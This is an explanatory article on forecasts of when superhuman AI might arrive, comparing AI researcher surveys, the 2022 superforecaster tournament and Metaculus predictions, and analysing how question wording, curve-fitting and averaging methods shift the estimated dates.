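# Was superhuman AI at least five years away in 2024? The forecasts, the evidence and the disagreement

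## What the forecast says and how to read it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers had debated such forecasts for decades, but the debate became public in 2023, after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and then a stronger model, GPT-4. Most of the debate was about AI roughly as capable as people, but some was about AI far more capable than people, which some writers called "godlike AI". A common view in 2024 was that godlike AI was at least five years away.

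The five-year claim is that godlike AI will not exist before 2029. Many people held this view, often only by implication, since anyone who expected no human-level machines before the 2030s had to expect no godlike ones either. Elon Musk, for one, loudly took the opposite view. In April 2024 he predicted that AI would exceed all human intelligence within five years, and Cheddar's *AI Intelligence Will Be Smarter Than Some Humans Within a Year* noted his poor record on dates for self-driving cars. As of December 2026, a little over two of the five years remain, so nobody can score either forecast yet.

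### Godlike or merely human-level

Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than fifty AI start-ups, made the phrase "God-like AI" widely known in April 2023 with *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay in the *Financial Times* (2023). He thought the usual abbreviation, AGI (artificial general intelligence), hid how momentous the technology would be. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world, and he said that nobody had built one yet.

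Hogarth used the phrase "God-like AI" in two ways. For much of the essay it is a vivid name for AGI, the stated goal of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Later he distinguishes the two, writing that a lot of the debate is about how soon AGI will arrive and whether it will then be God-like or "merely 'human level'". Only the second sense is useful for forecasting. In that sense, God-like AI far exceeds the best humans at almost everything, including science and strategy. Some researchers rejected the whole idea. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, called it hype that companies used to attract attention and capital.

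Human-level AI could do a person's job, while godlike AI could also do things that no person, and perhaps no organisation, can do. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes systems that run hundreds of times faster than people and form groups more effective than any human group, so that they could replace whole companies or nations. Anything godlike is also at least human-level, so the chance of godlike AI arriving before 2029 can't be higher than the chance of human-level AI arriving by then. How much lower it should be depends on how long it takes to get from human-level to godlike AI. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* expects a short gap, because in chess and Go, AI went from first beating professionals to beating everyone in only a few years.

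### The milestones people forecast

AGI is roughly AI that matches humans across cognitive work, but definitions vary a good deal. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the bar at the median human. According to press reports collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

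Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of AGI. His "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while "full AGI" covers the entire human range, including developing new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. His forecast for AGI could therefore be given as 2028 or the early 2030s, depending on the definition.

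By 2026, AGI forecasts had become hard to score because people disagreed about what counted as AGI. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd answers no, because current systems beat people at some cognitive tasks but do worse than almost everyone at others. He wrote it because a growing number of people were saying yes. Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, concludes that the term now makes different listeners think of entirely different things. The five-year claim mostly avoids this problem because it is about superhuman AI, which is a much higher bar than AGI.

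Surveys of AI researchers use tighter wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task better than people can and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same standard to every occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, a gap of 69 years, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two dates should therefore be close. The questions also had different lead-ins, so the switch from tasks to occupations may not explain the whole gap. An older survey used the name HLMI for machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar.

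Transformative AI is a different sort of milestone because it is defined by its effects. It means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which can't happen unless people use it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), therefore separates when a capability first exists from when it is deployed and when it transforms society. American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. AI may spread much faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Still, a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The five-year claim is about when the technology first exists, so one godlike system in a company's data centre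 at the end of 2028 would refute it, even if nobody outside the company had used it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones that track the automation of AI research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as AI that the leading AI company would keep for coding even if that meant firing its human software engineers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds two more advanced milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would rather rely on alone than use the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In November 2026 the group put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Even if a TED-AI arrived by then, the claim that superhuman AI was at least five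 years away in 2024 would still hold unless far stronger AI also arrived by the end of 2028.

Superintelligence, or ASI, is the highest level. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. People still use this early definition. A TED-AI that only just beat the experts would not meet it. Godlike AI is the strongest form of superintelligence.

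The AI of 2023 and 2024 was a long way below any of this, though it was improving quickly. Henshall (2024), in *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, reported that GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 298 out of 400 on the American bar exam, in the top tenth of test-takers, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored 213, in the bottom tenth. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* informally grades GPT-4's writing as roughly undergraduate level in every subject, and that of Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, as roughly graduate level. These grades cover only prose and leave out most of what a graduate student does. The models wrote useful code, and late in 2024 OpenAI began selling models trained to reason at length before answering. But they lost track of what they were doing on long projects and kept little from one session to the next. Sarma and colleagues note that GPT-4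 scored 27% on a scale where 100% stands for a well-educated adult, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises a Google DeepMind scheme with five levels of AGI. The scheme puts the systems of about 2024 on the lowest level, "Emerging", which is comparable to an unskilled human. The fifth level requires performance above all humans.

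### A claim about the early years

"At least five years away" is a claim about the chance that superhuman AI arrives within five years. Readers can easily mistake it for a claim about the median, the date by which a forecaster gives even odds of arrival. A forecaster whose median is twenty years away may still see a real chance of arrival in the first five.

A simple model shows how large that chance is. Suppose that the risk of arrival is constant, so that every year which begins without godlike AI carries the same chance of bringing it. The probability that it has still not arrived then halves every m years, where m is the median. After five years it stands at 2^(−5/m), and so

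P(within 5 years) = 1 − 2^(−5/m).

For a median of 20 years, 2^(−5/20) is about 0.84, which leaves a 16% chance of arrival within five years. Other medians give these figures:

| Median, in years from now | Chance within 5 years |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 50 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |

For the formula to give a 95% chance that nothing arrives within five years, m has to be about 68 years, which from 2024 means a median in the 2090s. So anyone who was that sure of the five-year claim but expected godlike AI by mid-century needed a separate reason to think its arrival was less likely per year in the first five years than later.

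Several things push the early probability below the constant-risk figure. Companies need time to build data centres and train models, some necessary ability may still be missing, and godlike AI has to come after human-level AI. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-range questions, had a median near 2070 for AGI. The formula would give them about 11% by 2030, but in Henshall's account they said 1%. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues polled a year later happened to come close to the formula. With their median of 2047, it gives 11% by 2027, and they said 10%.

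Real forecasts also have a longer tail than a constant-risk formula gives. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses the published forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project known for short timelines. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was four years away, with a 10% chance that it would arrive within one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. A constant-risk formula with the same median would give a 16% chance for the first year and only about 1% for more than 25 years. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038. He gives it about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, compared with 25% under the formula, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years.

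The tail exists because forecasters don't know the yearly risk. The risk is high if present methods are enough, but it may stay low for decades if the field needs a new idea. Each year that passes without superhuman AI makes the second case more likely. The formula is therefore useful for checking whether two of a person's statements are consistent, but it is a poor substitute for the distribution itself.

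### Three positions that sound alike

"Not before 2029" covers five years and leaves everything afterwards open. A person who expects godlike AI in 2030 can hold it without contradiction.

"Probably decades away" describes where most of the probability lies. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* recalls a podcast of June 2023 whose host, Soroush Pour, thought machines more intelligent than people were unlikely for at least a few decades, while his guest thought them likely within a few years. Pour's "unlikely" leaves room for an early arrival, and a median of 20 or 30 years is consistent with a chance of 10% or more before 2029, so his position is not a stronger version of the five-year claim, though it sounds like one. In October 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a well-known sceptic, said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and possibly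 much longer. He flatly ruled out only the next year or two.

"The date cannot be known" is a position about evidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the building of superintelligence, defends it in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Fusion power, by contrast, has been forecast as twenty years away for the past fifty years. These hand-picked cases show only that forecasts can err in either direction, but that is enough to cast doubt on a confident "not before 2029" as much as on a confident "by 2029". People who hold this position can still make a guess. MIRI would not be surprised by superintelligence in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years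 away.

### Why a small early probability can matter

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L if godlike AI arrives within five years. The precaution is worth its cost when the probability of arrival times L exceeds C. At 16%, the loss has to be more than about six times the cost. At 1%, it has to be more than a hundred times the cost, which is hard for most policies to meet but easy if the loss is close to a catastrophe for all of humanity. Ord compares a minister who plans only for late arrival to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans only for no eruption. The mayor still has to plan for an eruption, even though experts find "no eruption" credible.

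Sarma and colleagues point out that this reasoning can justify any extra spending on precaution if the imagined disaster is large enough, while the harms of precaution are diffuse and hard to measure. These include rules that favour big incumbents over start-ups, obstacles to open-source work, and research that nobody pursues. They prefer measures that would be useful whenever superhuman AI arrives, such as staff who can test AI systems and a public record of what those systems can do. They think security rules should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists.

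Waiting for better evidence is also risky, since such preparations take years and the evidence may stay ambiguous until very late. But a short timeline also weakens the case for slow projects. A safeguard that takes eight years to work won't help if superhuman AI arrives in five, so a government that takes the early risk seriously would have to spend some of that money on quicker and probably cruder measures.

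## Surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran its third Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The 2,778 participants had all published in the previous year at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. As far as Grace and colleagues know, this was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. AI Impacts had put nearly the same questions to researchers in 2016 and 2022, so the results show how opinion changed.

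In 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) by 2060. In 2023, it gave a 50% chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. Over the same year, the 50% date for FAOL, which applies the same standard to every occupation, moved from 2164 to 2116. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for HLMI had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060.

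Researchers' forecast for human-level AI came forward by 13 years between the two later surveys, and the release of ChatGPT in that period may well explain much of the change. But their forecasts for particular tasks on the way there hardly moved. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the date by which they gave AI a 50% chance of doing the task came forward by only one year on average, and for 11 tasks it moved later.

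### How AI Impacts turned answers into dates

AI Impacts randomly split the researchers between two question framings. Half got the "fixed-probabilities" framing and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the "fixed-years" framing and estimated the chance that the milestone would come within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for FAOL).

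Three points are not a whole forecast, so Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers. They used the gamma distribution, which starts at the survey date, has a long tail and takes its entire form from two numbers, one for shape and one for scale. Then they averaged the curves year by year. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that person i gives to arrival within t years, the combined forecast for N people is

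F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N,

and the 50% date is the year in which F(t) reaches one half. The HLMI curve combines the answers of 1,714 people and the FAOL curve those of 774, because AI Impacts put most questions to only part of the sample.

An average like this can describe a view that nobody holds. If one researcher gives 60% and another gives 0%, the average is 30%.

### What the answers imply for 2029

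Linear interpolation between 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047 gives a 14% chance of HLMI by 2029. Taken together, the researchers surveyed in 2023 therefore considered HLMI unlikely by then, but the chance they gave it is too large to ignore.

The raw answers point to a similar or slightly lower figure. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, analysed them and found that the median researcher in the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 10% chance within five years, by October 2028. The median researcher in the fixed-years group gave it a 10% chance within ten years. Individual answers varied widely. About 15% of the fixed-years group gave HLMI at least a 50% chance within ten years, and at least as many gave it no chance.

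All these figures are for human-level AI. Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 60%. If HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and vastly superhuman AI has a 10% chance of following within two years, the chance of both is about 1%.

That 1% is probably too low. It comes from multiplying medians from different groups of people and treating the length of the second step as independent of the first. If HLMI arrived within four years, AI would have been improving very fast, and whatever drove that speed would probably shorten the second step too. If vastly superhuman AI followed at once, the chance would be close to the full 14%.

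Even 14% isn't a strict upper limit, because HLMI requires machines to do every task, including manual ones, more cheaply than people. Respondents thought it would take 17 years for AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house. An AI that outdid every scientist and strategist but couldn't wire a house wouldn't count as HLMI, though many people would call it superhuman.

### Two questions and a gap of 69 years

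The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL, which ought to be close, were 69 years apart in the 2023 survey and more than 60 years apart in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't know what causes it.

They offer several possible causes. Before answering the FAOL question, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon at work may make full automation seem more distant than thinking about "tasks" in general. Some people may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And some respondents may have answered as if FAOL meant that employers had replaced their workers,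 even though the question told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". That misreading is easy to make, since even Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability.

The size of the gap shows up even before any curve-fitting. These are the median raw answers, as Adamczewski reports them:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
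| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The HLMI forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. Researchers in the fixed-probabilities group, who were asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, typically said in 20 years. Those in the fixed-years group, who were asked for the chance within 20 years, typically said 30%. After curve-fitting and averaging, the 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second, so a small change in wording doubled the estimated time. Grace and colleagues don't know which framing is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. The 2047 forecast is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

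The task forecasts contain another inconsistency. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, three years longer than they expected HLMI to take. But people solve such problems, so HLMI would have to as well, and it can't sensibly come first. The group's forecasts therefore conflict, though individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions.

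A researcher with a settled view of when HLMI would arrive would give roughly the same date however the question was asked. Few of these researchers had such a view, since only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about the timing. They also seem to have been largely unaware of how much they disagreed, since just 10% thought their view of the date differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher's.

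Another piece of evidence favours the HLMI date over the FAOL date. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. If that pace continued without accelerating, the median wait would be 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for FAOL. But each estimate covers only one area, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the median one.

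The choice between the two questions matters less for the five-year claim than for the median. The combined FAOL forecast doesn't reach 10% until 2037. On either question, researchers thought human-level machines were unlikely before 2029. The dispute is over whether the chance was nearer one in seven or one in fifty.

### Who answered and who did not

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% of those with working addresses replied. That rate is normal for a large expert survey, but the results could be biased if people with strong views about AI were more likely to reply. To reduce this risk, AI Impacts described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paid each participant $50 for about 16 minutes of work.

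Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 people who had replied with 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were about 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and people with at least 1,000 citations and people in Asia were also less likely to take part. Citation counts made no significant difference to HLMI dates, but people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a sample with more of them would have given a somewhat earlier date.

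The effect of the shortage of industry researchers is harder to judge. By 2023 a handful of companies were training the strongest models, and their staff could see results months before anyone else. They also stood to gain money and reputation from rapid progress. Including more of them might have made the forecast better informed, or might only have biased it toward earlier dates. Either way, participation bias looks like a smaller problem than the wording of the questions, which moved the date by decades.

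### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In December 2024 Adamczewski published a full reanalysis of the 2023 data, in which he objected to the curve-fitting on two grounds. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so in general it can't pass through three points, and AI Impacts was in effect changing some respondents' answers. The fitting rule made this worse because it minimised the sum of the squared differences between stated and fitted probabilities, Σ(pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)². It therefore treated an error from 99% to 94% as no worse than one from 50% to 45%, although the first makes the odds of failure about six times higher. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

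Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass exactly through all three points. The combined forecast barely changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The method of averaging made far more difference. Averaging the years doesn't work because some people answer "never". AI Impacts coded "never" as 100 million years, and the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL came out at about 784,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, but a minority who give high probabilities for early years can shift the whole curve earlier. In the fixed-years group, the mean chance of FAOL within ten years was 6%, while the median was zero. Adamczewski used the median, so his curve follows the middle respondent in each year. He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight because he considered them two wordings of one question.

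| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

His figures suggest that the typical researcher thought full automation was much less likely in the near future than the usual headline implies. The typical researcher's estimate doesn't reach 20% until 2048, one year after the HLMI curve reaches 50%. Respondents also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

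Adamczewski reports high confidence that the flexible curves are an improvement, moderate confidence in pooling the two questions and very low confidence in preferring the median to the mean. The better average depends on its use. The median fairly describes what the middle researcher believes. Someone deciding whether to pay for precautions has more reason to use the mean, because the minority who expect early arrival might be right and the median gives their numbers almost no weight.

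His complaint about selective quotation is easier to accept. He looked at the first 20 papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for human-level AI, six reported only HLMI and one reported both HLMI and FAOL. The sample is small, but it fits a wider pattern in which the HLMI date, 2047, became the one that "AI researchers expect" and the FAOL date, 2116, was rarely mentioned. People arguing for short timelines in 2024 generally quoted the earlier of the survey's two answers.

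### Doubts about scaling

In a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scholarly societies, 76% of 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

Sceptics could fairly use this result against anyone who claimed that bigger models alone would soon be enough. It is weak evidence about dates, because the question didn't specify one. A researcher might doubt that scaling would reach AGI and still expect somebody to find the missing idea by 2028. The word "current" is also ambiguous. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four drivers of recent progress: training on more data, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), letting models reason for longer before they answer, and software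 that lets them act as agents. A respondent who had only the first in mind would have been judging a much narrower programme than the one companies were pursuing by 2025.

### How the milestone forecasts turned out

Nobody can check a forecast for 2047 yet, but the surveys also asked about narrower tasks, and some of the dates predicted for those have passed. The earliest list of tasks is in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which asked researchers when each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, would be "feasible", meaning that a top laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to.

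Levermore (2023) scored that list in February 2023. Because of the one-year allowance in the definition, he checked what researchers had expected within five and a half years of the survey. He estimated that they had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that ten were. These included writing simple Python code, transcribing speech as well as a person and playing poker well enough to win the World Series. Some of his rulings are debatable. For example, three months after ChatGPT's release, he judged that writing a high-scoring school essay was not yet feasible. His 90% range for the number of feasible tasks was 7 to 15.

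He also calculated a Brier score, the average of (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to be achieved 1.5 times sooner (0.29). So in early 2023 there was no sign that AI researchers' forecasts were systematically too late or too early.

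The score is less impressive than it sounds, because giving every task a 31% chance, the share that had been achieved, would also have scored about 0.21. Nobody knew that share in advance, so the researchers deserve credit for getting the overall pace right. They were worse at predicting which abilities would come first. Levermore found that text and code had progressed faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

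Respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks on the 2023 list at least an even chance within ten years. The tasks with at least even odds by 2028 included building a website that takes payments, fine-tuning an open-source language model and faking a new song by a well-known artist, all without human help. The software tasks, at least, seem to be on time or early. Todd notes that by April 2026 AI was 80% reliable on METR's test at tasks that take a skilled person three hours, a level that most forecasters on one panel hadn't expected until the end of the year.

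The forecasts for mathematics were badly wrong. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to take 35 years to match the best students in the Putnam competition, and 50 years to produce theorems fit for the top journals. By 2023 the combined forecast for such theorems had fallen to 22 years. The hardest task on the 2023 list was to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, with no human input beyond the list of problems. Respondents expected this to take 27 years, until about 2050.

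AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and posted the report in 2026. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences took part, and their median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. That was slightly later than the 2023 figure, even though Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad five months before the survey. By his account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the median date, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

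This miss is evidence against the researchers' dates for other kinds of research too, even though mathematics is an unusual case. It suits AI training well because a computer can check a proof and the model can practise against the checker. But the researchers had put open problems last on their list, after writing a publishable machine-learning paper (19 years) and after HLMI itself. They evidently expected that an AI able to do original mathematics would already be able to do nearly everything else, which turned out to be wrong. The miss is therefore also evidence against reading the 2026 proofs as a sign that HLMI is close.

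The arrival of HLMI depends on the slowest task to automate, which may well be a manual one like wiring a house, so the researchers' cautious forecasts for it could still prove right. Godlike AI depends much more on skill in science and strategy. The surveys' low odds for 2029 are therefore least reliable for the abilities most relevant to the five-year claim.

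## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and prediction platforms

AI Impacts chose its respondents for their skill at building AI, which is different from skill at forecasting it. Other groups had a record in forecasting. In the 2010s the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on political and economic events, mostly in the near future. The people who consistently did best became known as superforecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at about 1.5% of a self-selected group, and gives a Brier score of 0.146 for their pooled forecasts and 0.195 for those of ordinary participants (lower is better). It is less clear whether their skill carries over to a technology that doesn't exist yet.

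### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, Tetlock and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers worked on the same 59 long-range questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They first forecast alone, then debated the questions, with superforecasters and experts in separate groups. FRI then merged the groups into mixed teams and asked everyone to forecast again.

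FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for the long-range questions it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for guessing what other participants will say. It also gave prizes for good written arguments. The organisers hoped that the two sides would converge, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly moved either side.

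Two of the questions were about AGI. One asked for the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The other asked for the date of "advanced AI", meaning a single system that could survive a two-hour Turing test against hostile judges, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems at job-interview level and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the medians:

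| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |

The gap between the groups is large, but it is based on few people's answers. About 30 superforecasters answered each question. Only five AI experts answered the one about Bostrom, and the 9% is their median answer.

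Some accounts put the superforecasters' median for AGI at about 2081, but that date isn't among these results. FRI asked about three fixed years, so any median for the Bostrom question has to be interpolated. A straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures reaches 50% in 2077, while assuming a constant yearly risk gives 2070. The 2081 date may come from a separate exercise that put the superforecasters' estimates of computing costs into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and got a median of about 2080 for transformative AI. The superforecasters' direct estimate of 1% for 2030 is more useful for the five-year claim.

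Their other answers changed a lot with the wording of the question, as the AI researchers' did. After the tournament, FRI asked 78 superforecasters for the chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the economy as much. The median was 13%, whereas interpolating the Bostrom answers gives between 42% and 50% for the same year. Although only about 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI even odds by 2070, about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years.

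### The case against the tournament's forecasts

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Anyone who thinks ChatGPT and GPT-4 were important evidence about timelines therefore has a reason to discount the 1%.

The tournament's forecast of training costs failed even sooner. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* cites a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, and *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* quotes an estimate of $50 million, spent during 2022. So OpenAI passed the 2024 forecast around the time people were making it. Kokotajlo, who had reviewed FRI's analysis, was baffled that the median superforecaster expected the most expensive run of 2030 to cost only about $100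 million, when Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Another commenter replied that the numbers were low but not ridiculous, because nobody outside OpenAI had serious information about GPT-4 in the summer of 2022.

The mistake about costs undermines some of the tournament's results more than others. The median of about 2080 and a 3% chance for 2030 both came from a model that relied directly on the cost estimates. The superforecasters' own 1% was a direct judgment instead. But people who expected a $100 million training run in 2030 were probably picturing a much slower industry than the real one, so the error makes the 1% less credible too.

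Some participants also doubted how much the teams knew. In an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, says he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He says many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had disappointed people before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

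A defender could reply that these forecasters had earned some trust on other questions and didn't overreact to new developments. When FRI went back to a few of them in May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4, they mostly kept their forecasts, which could reflect either good judgment or stubbornness.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores 38 questions that have since resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all subjects, but both underestimated the pace of AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a probability of 9.3% to the score that AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems; 7.2% to its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge; and 20.1% to its score on QuALITY, a reading test. They had given 2.3% to AI reaching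 gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters' probabilities for these four outcomes averaged 9.7%, and experts' averaged 24.6%.

A good record on politics therefore didn't keep forecasters from underestimating AI. Four outcomes are a small sample, and three of them are language-model benchmarks that tend to rise together. But general caution about technology doesn't explain these underestimates, because both groups expected green hydrogen and carbon capture to advance faster than they did. Forecasters had also underestimated AI in 2021, when the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest on MATH and MMLU scores. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that their guesses were far too low. Forecasters guessed too low again in his follow-up for 2023.

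### Metaculus and its two AGI questions

Anyone can make forecasts on the website Metaculus, which combines them into a community estimate. Its questions stay open for years, so changes in the forecast dates show how opinion moved after ChatGPT's release. Two of the questions are about AGI, and both require a single system that can do four things.

For the "weak" question, the system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, get 90% on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, score in the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the full question, it has to fool hostile expert judges for two hours using text, images and sound. It also has to average at least 90% on MMLU, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt, and control a robot that can assemble a model car from its instructions.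 The robot and the judges account for much of the difference in difficulty. On the day the XPT closed, the median was 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the full one.

The full question's median then moved as follows:

| Date of the forecast | Median for the full question |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | 2040 |
| February 2023 | 2041 |
| February 2024 | 2031 |
| January 2025 | 2031 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |

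Over the year around GPT-4's release in March 2023, the date moved ten years earlier. Yearly snapshots can't separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of other events in those months. ChatGPT was already out by February 2023 but had made little visible difference by then. The date had also fallen by about 15 years over a few months in 2022, according to an XPT team's note that Hadshar reproduces. The weak question's date could move less because it was only about five years away to begin with.

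In January 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031. A straight line between the two gives about 38% by 2029. The chance of godlike AI by then has to be lower. Still, people who took Metaculus seriously at the end of 2024 had no grounds for being nearly certain that it was at least five years away.

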